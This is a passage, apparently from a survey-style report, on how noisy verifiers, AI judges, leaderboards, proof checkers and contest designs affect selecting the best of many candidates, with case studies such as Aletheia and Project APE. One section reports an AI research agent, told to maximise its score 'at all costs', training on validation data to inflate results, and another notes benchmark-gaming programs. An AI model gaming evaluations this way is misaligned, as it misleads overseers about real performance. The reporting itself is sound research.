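Flipping 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of what a perfect verifier added over a random choice. The formula gives a ceiling of about 70% for a verifier with this error rate if p is 21% on every question, but the questions varied in difficulty. When only one of the 32 answers to a question is right, the verifier also accepts about three wrong ones, so the pipeline has little more than a one in four chance of picking the right one.

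A check of format alone correctly identified well-formed answers, but it was almost useless for selection because those answers were hardly more likely to be correct than any others.

Hou also used the flawed verifiers to train the model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from an accurate verifier, so the errors did no measurable harm. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas selection relies on the few verdicts that decide the winner. But averaging could not correct a verifier that measured the wrong thing. After training with the format check, the model gave well-formed answers 97% of the time but achieved only 16% to 30% of the possible improvement in accuracy.

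Hou's flips were random, but a real check makes more mistakes on some problems than on others. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems that took two attempts to produce an accepted solution, the experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong. This rose to 35% on problems that took three or four attempts, and to 49% on those that took five to eight. Rao and colleagues argue that large pools collect lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer.

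The formula predicts this rise, because a long run of failures suggests that p is low. With a τ of 90% and an f of 5%, an accepted candidate is correct 95% of the time if p is 50%, but only 67% of the time if p is 10%. A seeker should therefore be more suspicious of a solution that passes after 1,000 failures than of one that passes on the first try. AI judges may not be strict enough. Rao and colleagues had two of them examine the same kind of solutions, and on the hardest problems one marked only 24% as wrong and the other only 13%.

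False verdicts can do more damage if a pipeline also uses the verifier to decide which partial solutions to continue. If the verifier rejects the start of a good solution, the pipeline never generates the rest. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that guiding the search with a verifier did better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but worse with many.

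### Running the check again

One remedy is to run an unreliable check several times on each candidate and take the majority verdict. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026), this works when the runs are independent and each accepts a correct candidate at least two thirds of the time and a wrong one at most one third of the time. The chance of a wrong majority verdict after k runs is then at most e^(−k/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs.

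A majority vote over repeated runs of an AI judge helps only if each run is right more than half the time, and AI judges often fail this condition on wrong candidates. Repetition makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of nine independent runs will accept it only 10% of the time, but if the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the majority will accept it 73% of the time.

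Iyengar shows that repeating the check lowers the ceiling whenever it raises acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones. This happened on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when Iyengar replaced one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 5%, from 50.7% to 53.4%, while acceptance of correct answers rose by less than 3%, from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. The average ceiling hardly moved, but the extra calls brought no benefit. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

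On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the share of correct final choices by 4.8 percentage points. A seeker can find out which case applies by running the judge repeatedly on a small sample of candidates already known to be right or wrong.

### How a leaderboard rewards luck

When a check returns a score, entrants can use it to plan their next attempt. This can lead to *overfitting*, which means doing well on particular test data by matching accidental features that new data won't share. Overfitting adds to the optimizer's curse because errors in the scores now guide the search too.

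Suppose a leaderboard scores entries on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant guesses every answer at random. Entries average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of 100 should score about 54%. The entrant can do better by combining entries. After submitting 101 random entries, the entrant reverses every answer in those that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote across all 101. The combined entry should score about 60% on the leaderboard, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

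Kaggle guards against this much as Netflix did. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a private leaderboard based on different data decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the two leaderboards in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Bertran and colleagues also describe a study that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over.

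The size of the test set is one likely reason that luck has little effect on scores. With 5,000 test examples, chance moves the score of a model with 90% accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues mention another explanation, that competitors' models tend to make similar predictions, which leaves fewer chances for one of them to score well by luck.

A leaderboard can also reveal less about entries' scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed the Ladder, which updates the best score only when a new entry beats it and publishes that score in rounded form. Bertran and colleagues used a version that tells the entrant only whether an entry set a new record, which about five of 101 random entries would do. The entrant cannot tell which of the other entries scored below 50%, so the trick of reversing the bad guesses fails.

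Counting the leaderboard's possible replies gives a limit on overfitting. With 50 entries and at most seven records, there are about 14 million ways for the seventh record to come about. Each corresponds to one possible model, so the leaderboard's replies cannot lead the entrant to any model outside that list. With 5,000 test examples, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the seventh record-holder's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the first record-holder, the margin is 2.4 points.

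### Scores alone did little harm

Bertran and colleagues tested an AI research agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, on eight machine-learning tasks. The agent repeatedly changed a training program and saw its score on validation data, while the researchers kept a separate holdout. The scores on the two sets remained close, even in runs of several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, an agent that learned only whether it had set a record matched or slightly exceeded the holdout score of one that saw full scores.

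The results changed when the researchers gave the agent the validation data itself and told it to maximise its score "at all costs". On several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added errors to the data so that cheating would improve the score. The agent often trained its model on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

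To tell real improvements from false ones, Bertran and colleagues had another AI agent compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 128 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data. The attempt failed for all 38 of the inflated results and for only six of the other 64. A prompt that short can describe a good strategy but can't record the accidental features of thousands of validation examples.

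Unreliable scoring can look like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents on past Kaggle competitions. In earlier systems, agents split their own data and reported their own scores. Their results could get worse the longer they searched. AIRA2 instead scores every candidate outside the agents' control, on one fixed set of hidden data, and uses a second hidden set for the final choice. After 72 hours, this raised the agents' average position on the simulated leaderboards by 18 to 20 percentile points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

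Most of the benefit seems to have come from consistent scoring, because choosing the final entry on the first hidden set worked almost as well as choosing it on the second. When each candidate is scored on a different split of the data, the winner may just have had the easiest split. A fixed set may also be unusually easy or hard, but every candidate is scored on the same data. Self-reporting also let bugs through, including one that produced perfect scores regardless of the data.

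### A holdout after the search

Economists often have far less data. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) had an AI agent look for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent could edit one program, and a fixed evaluator measured the program's forecast errors over 65 past quarters. Shin ran the search three times, totaling 661 experiments, and logged every attempt.

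Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the winning programs on it. The table shows their typical errors divided by the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Experiments | Error in the search period | Error in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
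| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three programs seemed to beat the simple average during the search. On the holdout, one was worse than the average, and the best program's improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. Run 3 had also looked better than Run 1 during the search. Each run tried at least three times as many programs as there were quarters to test them on, so luck could affect which program won much more than in Bertran and colleagues' experiments.

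The holdout is also inconclusive about the two survivors. With only 36 quarters of data, their advantage could be due to chance. Shin also points out that the language model's training data may have included information about the later period, even though the data for that period were not in its workspace.

Shin's rule is to score the holdout only once. A researcher who sees a bad result, revises the program and tests it again on the same quarters is using the holdout as another leaderboard.

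Shin asked for a way to tune one forecasting method and told the agent not to combine it with others, although the instructions also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, the searches drifted away from the assigned method, a change visible in the log but not in the scores. In Run 2, the most accurate on the holdout, the agent built a different way of combining the forecasts.

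### Good scores without good work

A holdout protects against luck, but it cannot correct a flaw it shares with the original test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors. The benchmark times each program in isolation on a fixed input, so an agent can write one that looks fast in the test but breaks or slows down elsewhere. Timing it again in the same way would produce another good score. The same paper reports tests of its self-improving agents on several benchmarks other than the one used to select them, so a trick that works on only one benchmark is less likely to be mistaken for general progress.

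Human contestants can also put their effort into whatever raises the score. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which entrants divide their time between creative work, which benefits from expertise, and mechanical work, such as trying many settings of a standard program. Both raise the score, but the seeker wants the creative work. In the model, competition shifts less able entrants toward mechanical work. Better AI makes mechanical work more productive, and beyond a certain point everyone does only mechanical work, so the seeker can learn nothing about ability from the ranking. Concentrating the prize money on the top places encourages more creative work.

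Qiu and colleagues used a language model to identify the techniques in nearly 1,500 Kaggle programs. More able contestants used about the same number of mechanical techniques as others but about 50% more creative ones, and scored about 4% higher. This fits the model of contests without strong AI. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they don't test the prediction that rankings will become uninformative. The distinction between creative and mechanical work also matters less to a seeker who only wants accurate predictions, as long as the mechanical work makes a program more accurate on new data.

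### What exact checks leave unchecked

Some checks have no false positives. A proof checker, such as the one for the programming language Lean, confirms that every step in a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat these checkers as the case in which resampling has no ceiling. They correspond to the column where f is 0 in the table for pass/fail checks, where success becomes almost certain as the pool grows. A checker that wrongly rejects some valid proofs only makes the search longer.

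An exact check also gives feedback that an agent can safely follow. Lu had a search program repair small logic programs with eight yes-or-no inputs. The checker tried all 256 combinations of inputs and, if the repair was wrong, returned one on which it failed. The search then skipped every repair that would fail on a combination it had already seen. It found the same correct repairs as it did without the feedback, but with about 10 calls to the checker on average instead of 1,094. Because the checker covered every possible case, a repair that passed could not fail later on an untested one. But the number of cases doubles with each added input and exceeds a trillion with 40 inputs, so most software can only be tested on a sample of cases. A formal proof can cover all the cases in one argument.

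Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original question. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may have an unintended meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion has a valid proof. An automated search that tries thousands of approaches could easily find such a loophole. Lu therefore treats the link between acceptance and correctness as a separate assumption, which a reliable checker does not guarantee. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original question, including in AI work on the Erdős problems, a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

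Most research has no formal proof to check, and an AI reviewer that searches for errors is a much weaker substitute. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a claim may survive review only because the reviewer missed the flaw. If the model that proposed the argument and the one that reviewed it both accept the same false step, the error goes undetected. Numerical checks can also miss errors, and some of the checks in the paper used only one set of random numbers.

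Exact checks also cannot rank the candidates they accept. If a system produces 1,000 valid proofs, the checker accepts them all, whether they settle an important question or restate a known result. A seeker who can read only ten of them still needs a judge to choose which ten.

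## How have automated research systems chosen among their own results?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on 700 mathematical problems listed as open. Four new results passed checking. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tallies the outcomes of the rest.

The problems came from a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023 to catalogue Paul Erdős's questions. A problem is listed as "open" on the site if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often had to work out what Erdős meant, and that 111 problems went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because somebody rediscovered an old solution.

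### From 700 problems to four new results

Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it with an AI verifier that also uses ordinary language, and revises it. Feng and colleagues had too few experts to read an answer to every problem, so they read only the 212 answers that the verifier marked as potentially correct.

| Stage | Who checked | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | | 700 |
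| Potentially correct solutions | AI verifier | 212 |
| Solutions with a clear verdict | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Answers the intended question | Specialists | 13 |
| Apparently new | Specialists, after searching the literature | 4 |

The mathematicians could not give a clear verdict on 12 solutions, sometimes because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The team had not given Aletheia the website's definitions, so when a technical term had two accepted meanings, it often picked the wrong one. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

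That left 13 solutions to the intended problems. For five problems, Aletheia had found a published solution. For four more, it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered another.

The last four seem to be new, although two of them solve only one part of a problem. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions. The team judges that none of the four would justify a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. Mathematicians and AI systems later extended one of them, the solution to problem 1051, into a paper.

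The AI verifier saved the team from reading 488 answers, but it also accepted many wrong ones. If every answer it rejected was wrong, it accepted about 22% of the wrong solutions (137 out of 625). The true rate is higher if it rejected some correct solutions or if Aletheia sometimes returned no solution. The mathematicians graded only the solutions the verifier accepted, so the counts do not show how many correct solutions it rejected.

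Reviewers, most of them not specialists, then cut the 212 solutions to 27. Since 63 of the 212 were technically correct, the reviewers must have dropped at least 36 valid proofs, presumably because most of these answered the wrong question. Feng and colleagues accept that this quick filter may have been less reliable than a careful reading. Careful readers also disagreed about Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted it, but the fifth considered one step too loosely justified, and discussion did not settle the matter.

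The slowest part for the team was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question, rather than checking the proofs. They also scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that the four rediscovered solutions had not come straight from a published source. Reading the logs cannot rule out that the model had learned a solution during training and reproduced it without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

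### How much of the loss would a proof checker remove?

Of the 200 solutions with a clear verdict, four were new answers to the intended problem. Of the other 196, 137 were wrong, 50 answered the wrong question, and nine were already known. A formal proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong solutions, about 70% of the 196, and accepted the remaining 63. This would have raised the share of new results from 4 in 200 to 4 in 63, but the team would still have had to do its slowest work on all 63.

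This assumes that Aletheia could have written every correct proof in a formal language. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, which limits the results a formal proof can draw on.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalized the proofs in Lean. It also reports that on 1 August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates.

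How much checking remains after a certificate passes depends on the problem. When many specialists have worked on a question for years, they agree on what it means and would probably know of an earlier solution, so a valid proof leaves little to check. Many of the Erdős problems were open because they were obscure, so much work remained after the proofs had passed. An expert can reduce that work by writing a formal statement of each problem before the system starts looking for proofs. The expert then interprets each problem only once, however many proofs the system tries, but somebody still has to search the literature for earlier solutions.

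Without a formal check, errors can reach publication. Voss (2026), in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*, reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October and withdrew three within 24 hours because a sign error had spread through proofs that depended on each other. That withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only the errors readers found in a day.

### A tournament for economics papers

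Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, uses AI agents that choose a policy to study, collect public data, run the analysis and write the paper. They produced 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. Because economists cannot prove that a tax reduced smoking the way mathematicians prove a theorem, the project has an AI model compare its papers with published ones.

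In Social Catalyst Lab's Project APE, Anthropic's Claude Code does most of the work. According to a summary of the project, 11 models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research tools, reports that another step checks whether the code runs and reproduces the paper's figures. The entry also quotes the project's warning that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that they should not guide policy.

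Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, then judges the papers in pairs. It replaced Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) described in February. The project does not tell the model which papers come from AI, and it swaps the papers' order to cancel out position bias. It instructs the model to favour new questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, even when a study finds no effect.

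A rating system called TrueSkill turns the match results into a ranking. It describes each paper's quality with a bell curve, where the mean μ is the best estimate and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. After a match, the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was surprising. A paper's σ shrinks with more matches. APE ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate because the true rating is very probably higher.

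For example, a paper with a μ of 30 and a σ of 2 scores 24. A paper with a higher μ of 33 but a σ of 5 scores only 18, so it ranks lower until it has played more matches. This guards against the optimizer's curse by keeping papers from topping the table after a few lucky wins. But σ measures only how uncertain the system is about the judge's preferences. After thousands of matches, the ranking would reflect Gemini's preferences very precisely, even if Gemini were wrong about which papers are better.

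### Weak ideas or weak execution?

Published papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to find out why by scoring ideas and execution separately for 912 APE papers and 41 papers from two leading economics journals.

To score the ideas, Li had a model summarize each paper's abstract and introduction in a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on where past papers had been published, estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. Their estimates averaged 47.1% for the published papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. To score the execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated each full paper on six aspects, such as data quality. The published papers averaged 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84.

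The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for 71% of the difference in quality, which matches 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps. This figure compares the sizes of two gaps measured by different judges, so it does not mean that better ideas would close 71% of the gap in the tournament. A paper's tournament position correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22). That difference is also hard to interpret, because the same Gemini model scored the execution and judged the matches.

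The idea scores have their own weaknesses. The models were trained mainly on publication decisions in management research, with labels based on journal prestige. One model gave the AI papers an average 31% chance of being exceptional and the other gave them 2%, though both rated the ideas in the published papers higher.

About 74% of the AI papers used the same basic method, difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the published ones, a gap that does not depend on anyone's opinion of quality. The method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. It suits APE, which searches for policy changes to study, so the pipeline itself may be narrowing the range of questions it studies.

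The AI papers did almost as well as the published ones on robustness checks, which test whether a result holds after small changes to the analysis. They were furthest behind at explaining why a policy had its effect.

Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median published paper on both ideas and execution. But editors at leading journals had chosen the published papers from a much larger number of submissions, while the AI papers had passed only the system's own reviews. It would be fairer to compare the AI papers with all the papers that economists submit, or the best few AI papers with the published ones.

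### Better results on well-studied topics

In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) asked whether APE does better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. The study compared the abstracts of 981 AI papers and 41 published ones with about 1.7 million economics abstracts. A paper scored high on "literature support" if its abstract was very similar to its closest matches in that collection.

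Among AI papers, one standard deviation more support was associated with a rating 45 points higher on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. On the usual version of that scale, a 45-point lead gives about a 56% chance of winning. This advantage is small compared with the average gap of 480 points between published and AI papers.

The published papers' rating rose by only 11 points. Zampa takes the difference as a sign that the agents write better papers on familiar topics. If the judge just favored those topics, published papers on them should have gained about as much.

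The evidence for that argument is thin because the test included only 41 published papers. The 95% interval for these papers runs from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 56, so their true gain could be as large as the AI papers' 45. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on the TrueSkill score but not on the Elo rating. Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive and recommends repeating the test with human judges.

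If the pattern is real, a seeker who picks the highest-rated papers would favour well-studied topics, where another paper probably adds least.

### What can a single judge establish?

APE's tournament has sensible protections against bias. The project swaps the order of the papers and uses a Google model to judge papers written with Anthropic's, so the judge cannot directly favour its own writing. The judge also strongly prefers published papers, which suggests that it can recognise some of what journal editors value.

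Gemini may have an easier way to recognise the published papers, though. Zampa notes that it could have seen some of them during training, because economists usually circulate drafts long before publication. The published papers also scored much higher for data quality, so a judge that chose on data quality alone would often pick them.

A more basic limitation is that a judge comparing two papers has to choose one even if both are wrong, so the ranking does not show how many of the papers are credible. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), from the project's own team, write in *Verifying the Verifiers* that they could not afford to have experts review all 1,000 papers, so they did not know the papers' quality until they ran automated scans.

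In the scans, an AI verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Some of these errors invalidated the main result. For comparison, *The Economist* and the verification company Refine checked 100 papers that five top journals had accepted in 2026 and found a grave error in one in ten. The magazine warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. Refine used several AI models, and a person looked over the serious errors.

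The reliability of the figure of 842 depends on the verifier. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a verifier detects. The first reasoning models detected about 30%. By February 2026, 18 months later, the best models detected about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on papers with a single error. Recall was lower for papers with several errors, and a verifier's confidence was a poor guide to when a person should check its work.

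A scan with high recall can still raise false alarms. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an AI audit that closely checked 659 astrophysics papers and reported 872 "major errors". An astrophysicist checked a few of the claims about papers he knew and quickly found that the AI was wrong about some of them. In one case, the audit had listed a slightly generous description of the evidence as an error. Some of APE's 842 papers may therefore be sounder than the scan suggests, but false alarms would have to be very common for most of them to be reliable.

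The scan's results could be compared with the tournament ranking. If the judge is good at finding sound research, the 158 papers without a severe error should be concentrated near the top. If they are scattered throughout the ranking, the judge is rewarding something other than soundness.

### Choosing which experiments to run

AI-generated research ideas can seem better than they turn out to be. Li cites a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated ideas about language processing as more novel but less feasible than ideas from other experts. In Li's own data, the correlation between a paper's idea score and its execution score was only 0.10, so the quality of an idea barely predicted how well APE had carried it out.

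In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) could compare judgements with results directly, because a program can score every finished candidate. Their 12 tasks include finding patterns in gene activity, planning spacecraft routes and predicting brain activity. For each candidate, a model proposes an idea and writes code for it. Running the code shows how well the idea works, but a run can take up to 40 minutes on some tasks, so the researchers wanted to discard weak candidates before running them.

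Their selector is a language model trained to score candidates. It was trained on 40,733 earlier candidates for the same tasks, all with known results. In each training pair, one candidate had been among the best 5% and the other had not, and the selector was trained to score the better one higher. It did not have to predict exact results or rank the other 95% correctly.

The researchers tested the selector on 5,783 other candidates. When it discarded the lower-scoring half, it kept 82% of the top 5%, compared with the 50% expected from discarding at random, so each run was about 1.6 times as likely to test a top candidate. The selector kept more of the best candidates than AI judges that were only given instructions, whether these judges scored candidates individually, ranked them in groups or compared them in a six-round tournament. Showing a judge four similar candidates with their results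 made no significant difference. A model trained to predict each candidate's exact result did better than most of the instructed judges but worse than the selector, which had learned from pairs.

If quality and scores followed bell curves, a judge whose scores had a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.41 with quality would keep 82% of the top 5% of candidates when discarding the half it scored lowest. The same judge would lose nearly 60% of the pool's value if it had to choose the winner alone. It is much more useful for discarding half the pool because it only has to score the best candidates above the middle, and the real test then decides among those that remain.

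The researchers also gave the model only a brief summary of the task when it generated an idea, then the full description when it wrote the code. The ideas became more varied. The best 1% of candidates averaged 0.571 on a scale where 1 is the best result any candidate achieved on the task, compared with 0.524 when the model had the full description from the start. The standard errors are about 0.04, so the gain in performance is less certain than the gain in variety.

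Xu and colleagues then added both methods to an existing research system, SimpleTES. The combination reached a higher final score on all five tasks tested, and it needed fewer runs to match the original system's best result. On the gene task, it scored 0.918, compared with 0.906 for SimpleTES alone and 0.853 for the best existing method. The winning program used a technique from chemistry for finding the lowest-energy path between two states. On anomaly detection, the score rose from 0.629 to 0.679. In separate tests on two of the tasks, each method helped by itself, but using both worked best.

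Training the selector first required running 40,733 candidates, which reduces the overall saving in runs. That is about 3,400 per task, roughly twice the 1,600 candidates in one full SimpleTES search. Such a selector makes sense for a laboratory that works on the same task for a long time and keeps its old results, including the failures. It is less useful to someone with a new problem, and the experiment did not test whether a selector trained on some tasks works on others.

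### Reproducing papers and auditing agents

Researchers published counts for other systems in 2026, though most cover fewer stages than the Erdős study. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an AI system to 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. For 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, and for 923 it extended the analysis.

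These results need very different amounts of checking. A computer can confirm a faster calculation by running both versions and comparing the times and answers. Only an economist can tell whether an extension is interesting. The discrepancies fall in between, because a person has to find out whether the article or the AI system is wrong. At an hour each, checking 3,460 of them would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

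*The Economist* describes an experiment in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Problems with the AI's work and with the original papers caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies between the AI's results and the published ones. With better models, more of the discrepancies came from the original papers.

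Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories examined 135 papers written by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). No paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, and only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. If each agent wrote 15 papers, nearly half of those three agents' papers passed. A seeker using these agents could avoid most of the defective papers by testing a small sample from each agent before generating the rest.

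## What can be done when there are more candidates than evaluation can handle?

A seeker who drops the worst research agents after a small trial never has to check most of their papers. An organiser can also reduce checking by discouraging weak entries, discarding some after a quick screen, dividing the reviews differently, or looking for evidence that covers many candidates at once. All of these methods risk losing good candidates, and in a few cases researchers have measured how many are lost.

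### Limits, deposits and exclusion

*Markets for ideas* (Kireyev, 2020) examined both prizes and caps on entries per person, using a model fitted to data from a platform where major advertisers collect ideas. The model estimated how good each participant's ideas were likely to be and what they cost to produce. In simulations that kept the total prize money the same, the platform got better results with more prizes and a limit on how many one participant could win.

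Limiting how many prizes each participant can win gives strong participants less reason to submit a second or third idea, and gives everyone else a better chance. But offering more prizes can also attract more people, so combining the two may not reduce the number of ideas the jury has to read. Kireyev's measures of success include the total quality of the ideas, which matters less to an organizer who wants one excellent idea.

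A deposit deters weak entries more directly. In the earlier example of a $500 reward for a security flaw, a report that cost $1 to produce was worth sending even with a 1 in 500 chance of being right. Suppose the company also takes a $20 deposit and returns it only if the report is valid. Sending a report is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above about 1 in 25. For reports that barely meet that threshold, an engineer would need about 25 hours of checking to find a real flaw, instead of 500.

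The deposit hardly affects a careful finder with an even chance of being right, who risks losing $20 to gain $500. It would keep out people who cannot spare $20, and perhaps those who don't trust the company to judge fairly.

*Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) analyses exclusion from a later round as a penalty that needs no payment. In its basic model, people apply only if their work is above a certain quality, and that threshold falls as prizes grow, until almost everyone applies. The threat of exclusion gives applicants something to lose, because someone who sends a weak entry now may have to sit out when they have a better one. The penalty is useless if the contest runs only once or people can return under another name.

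### A shortlist of two

An organiser can also choose the entrants before they do the work. Liu and colleagues model a contest in which many people register and the organiser ranks them by ability, perhaps using their past ratings. Only the top few may compete. The organiser tells them the ability score of the best person who missed the cut, and they then decide how hard to work for a single prize.

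The finalists know that all their rivals are strong, so they work harder than they would in a contest open to everyone. With m finalists, the best performance approaches m/(2m − 1) times the highest possible ability as the number of registrants grows. That is 0.67 for two finalists, 0.60 for three and 0.53 for ten. Without a shortlist it is 0.50, so a shortlist of two raises the best performance by a third. The size of the shortlist does not change the entrants' total performance, because the finalists' extra work exactly replaces the work of the people left out.

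The result requires that doing twice as well costs a contestant twice as much. It also assumes that the organiser can measure ability accurately. Liu and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in simulations where observed ability was 60% true ability and 40% noise, and the shortlist of two still beat the open contest under all three ability distributions they tried. They also give an example with a limited number of registrants in which a longer shortlist is better.

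In the model, performance depends only on ability and effort, not luck, so a shortlist doesn't sacrifice any parallel path effect. On a problem where nobody knows what will work, a shortlist could lower the best result by much more than the extra effort raises it. If the results of equally able entrants follow a bell curve, the best of two is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. A shortlist based on past ratings would also exclude unexpected winners with no record in the field.

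Finalists competing for a prize work harder when told that the competition is strong. Telling one language model the same thing does not have this effect on its samples, so the 4/3 figure does not apply to them.

### Screening out the worst entries

If the entries have already arrived, the seeker can use a quick check to decide which ones the experts will read. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues, 2024) tested such checks on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests that the innovation company Hyve had run for large firms such as Lufthansa and Volkswagen. In each contest, experts had shortlisted 12 to 30 ideas, which the researchers counted as the good ones.

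They fitted each statistical model to 20 contests and used it to predict the shortlist of the 21st, repeating this until every contest had been left out once. This is reasonably close to what a seeker faces with a new contest. The models started with 14 measures of an idea, but the best method for selecting useful measures kept only one in all 21 rounds. That measure, *word atypicality*, is high when an idea shares few words with the other ideas in its contest.

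With the best model, a seeker could discard 44% of the ideas and lose 14% of the good ones. An idea left for the experts to read would be about 1.5 times as likely to be good as one from the full pool. Hyve's director had said that clients would accept losing 15% of the good ideas to discard a quarter of the pool, or 30% to discard half.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Bell and colleagues compared eight sets of measures and then chose the cut-off that looked best on the same 21 contests. The model also could not replace the experts at picking the best ideas.

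They report a more cautious screen that discarded 21% of the ideas without losing a first-place winner, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten of the contests had only 12 first-place winners in total, and discarding 21% of the ideas at random would spare all 12 about 6% of the time. The researchers also tried 3,283 combinations of measures and cut-offs for the first of the screen's two steps alone, so they were likely to find some that kept every winner by luck.

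A better test comes from a later contest, in which a consumer goods company collected 2,947 ideas and its own experts shortlisted 54 and funded five. A seeker could have discarded 62% of the ideas using word atypicality alone and kept all five funded ideas. A random cut that large would keep all five less than 1% of the time. Hyve's experts, who did not know what the company had chosen, also rejected 62% of the ideas, including four of the five it funded. However, they had been asked to pick good ideas, not to predict the company's decision.

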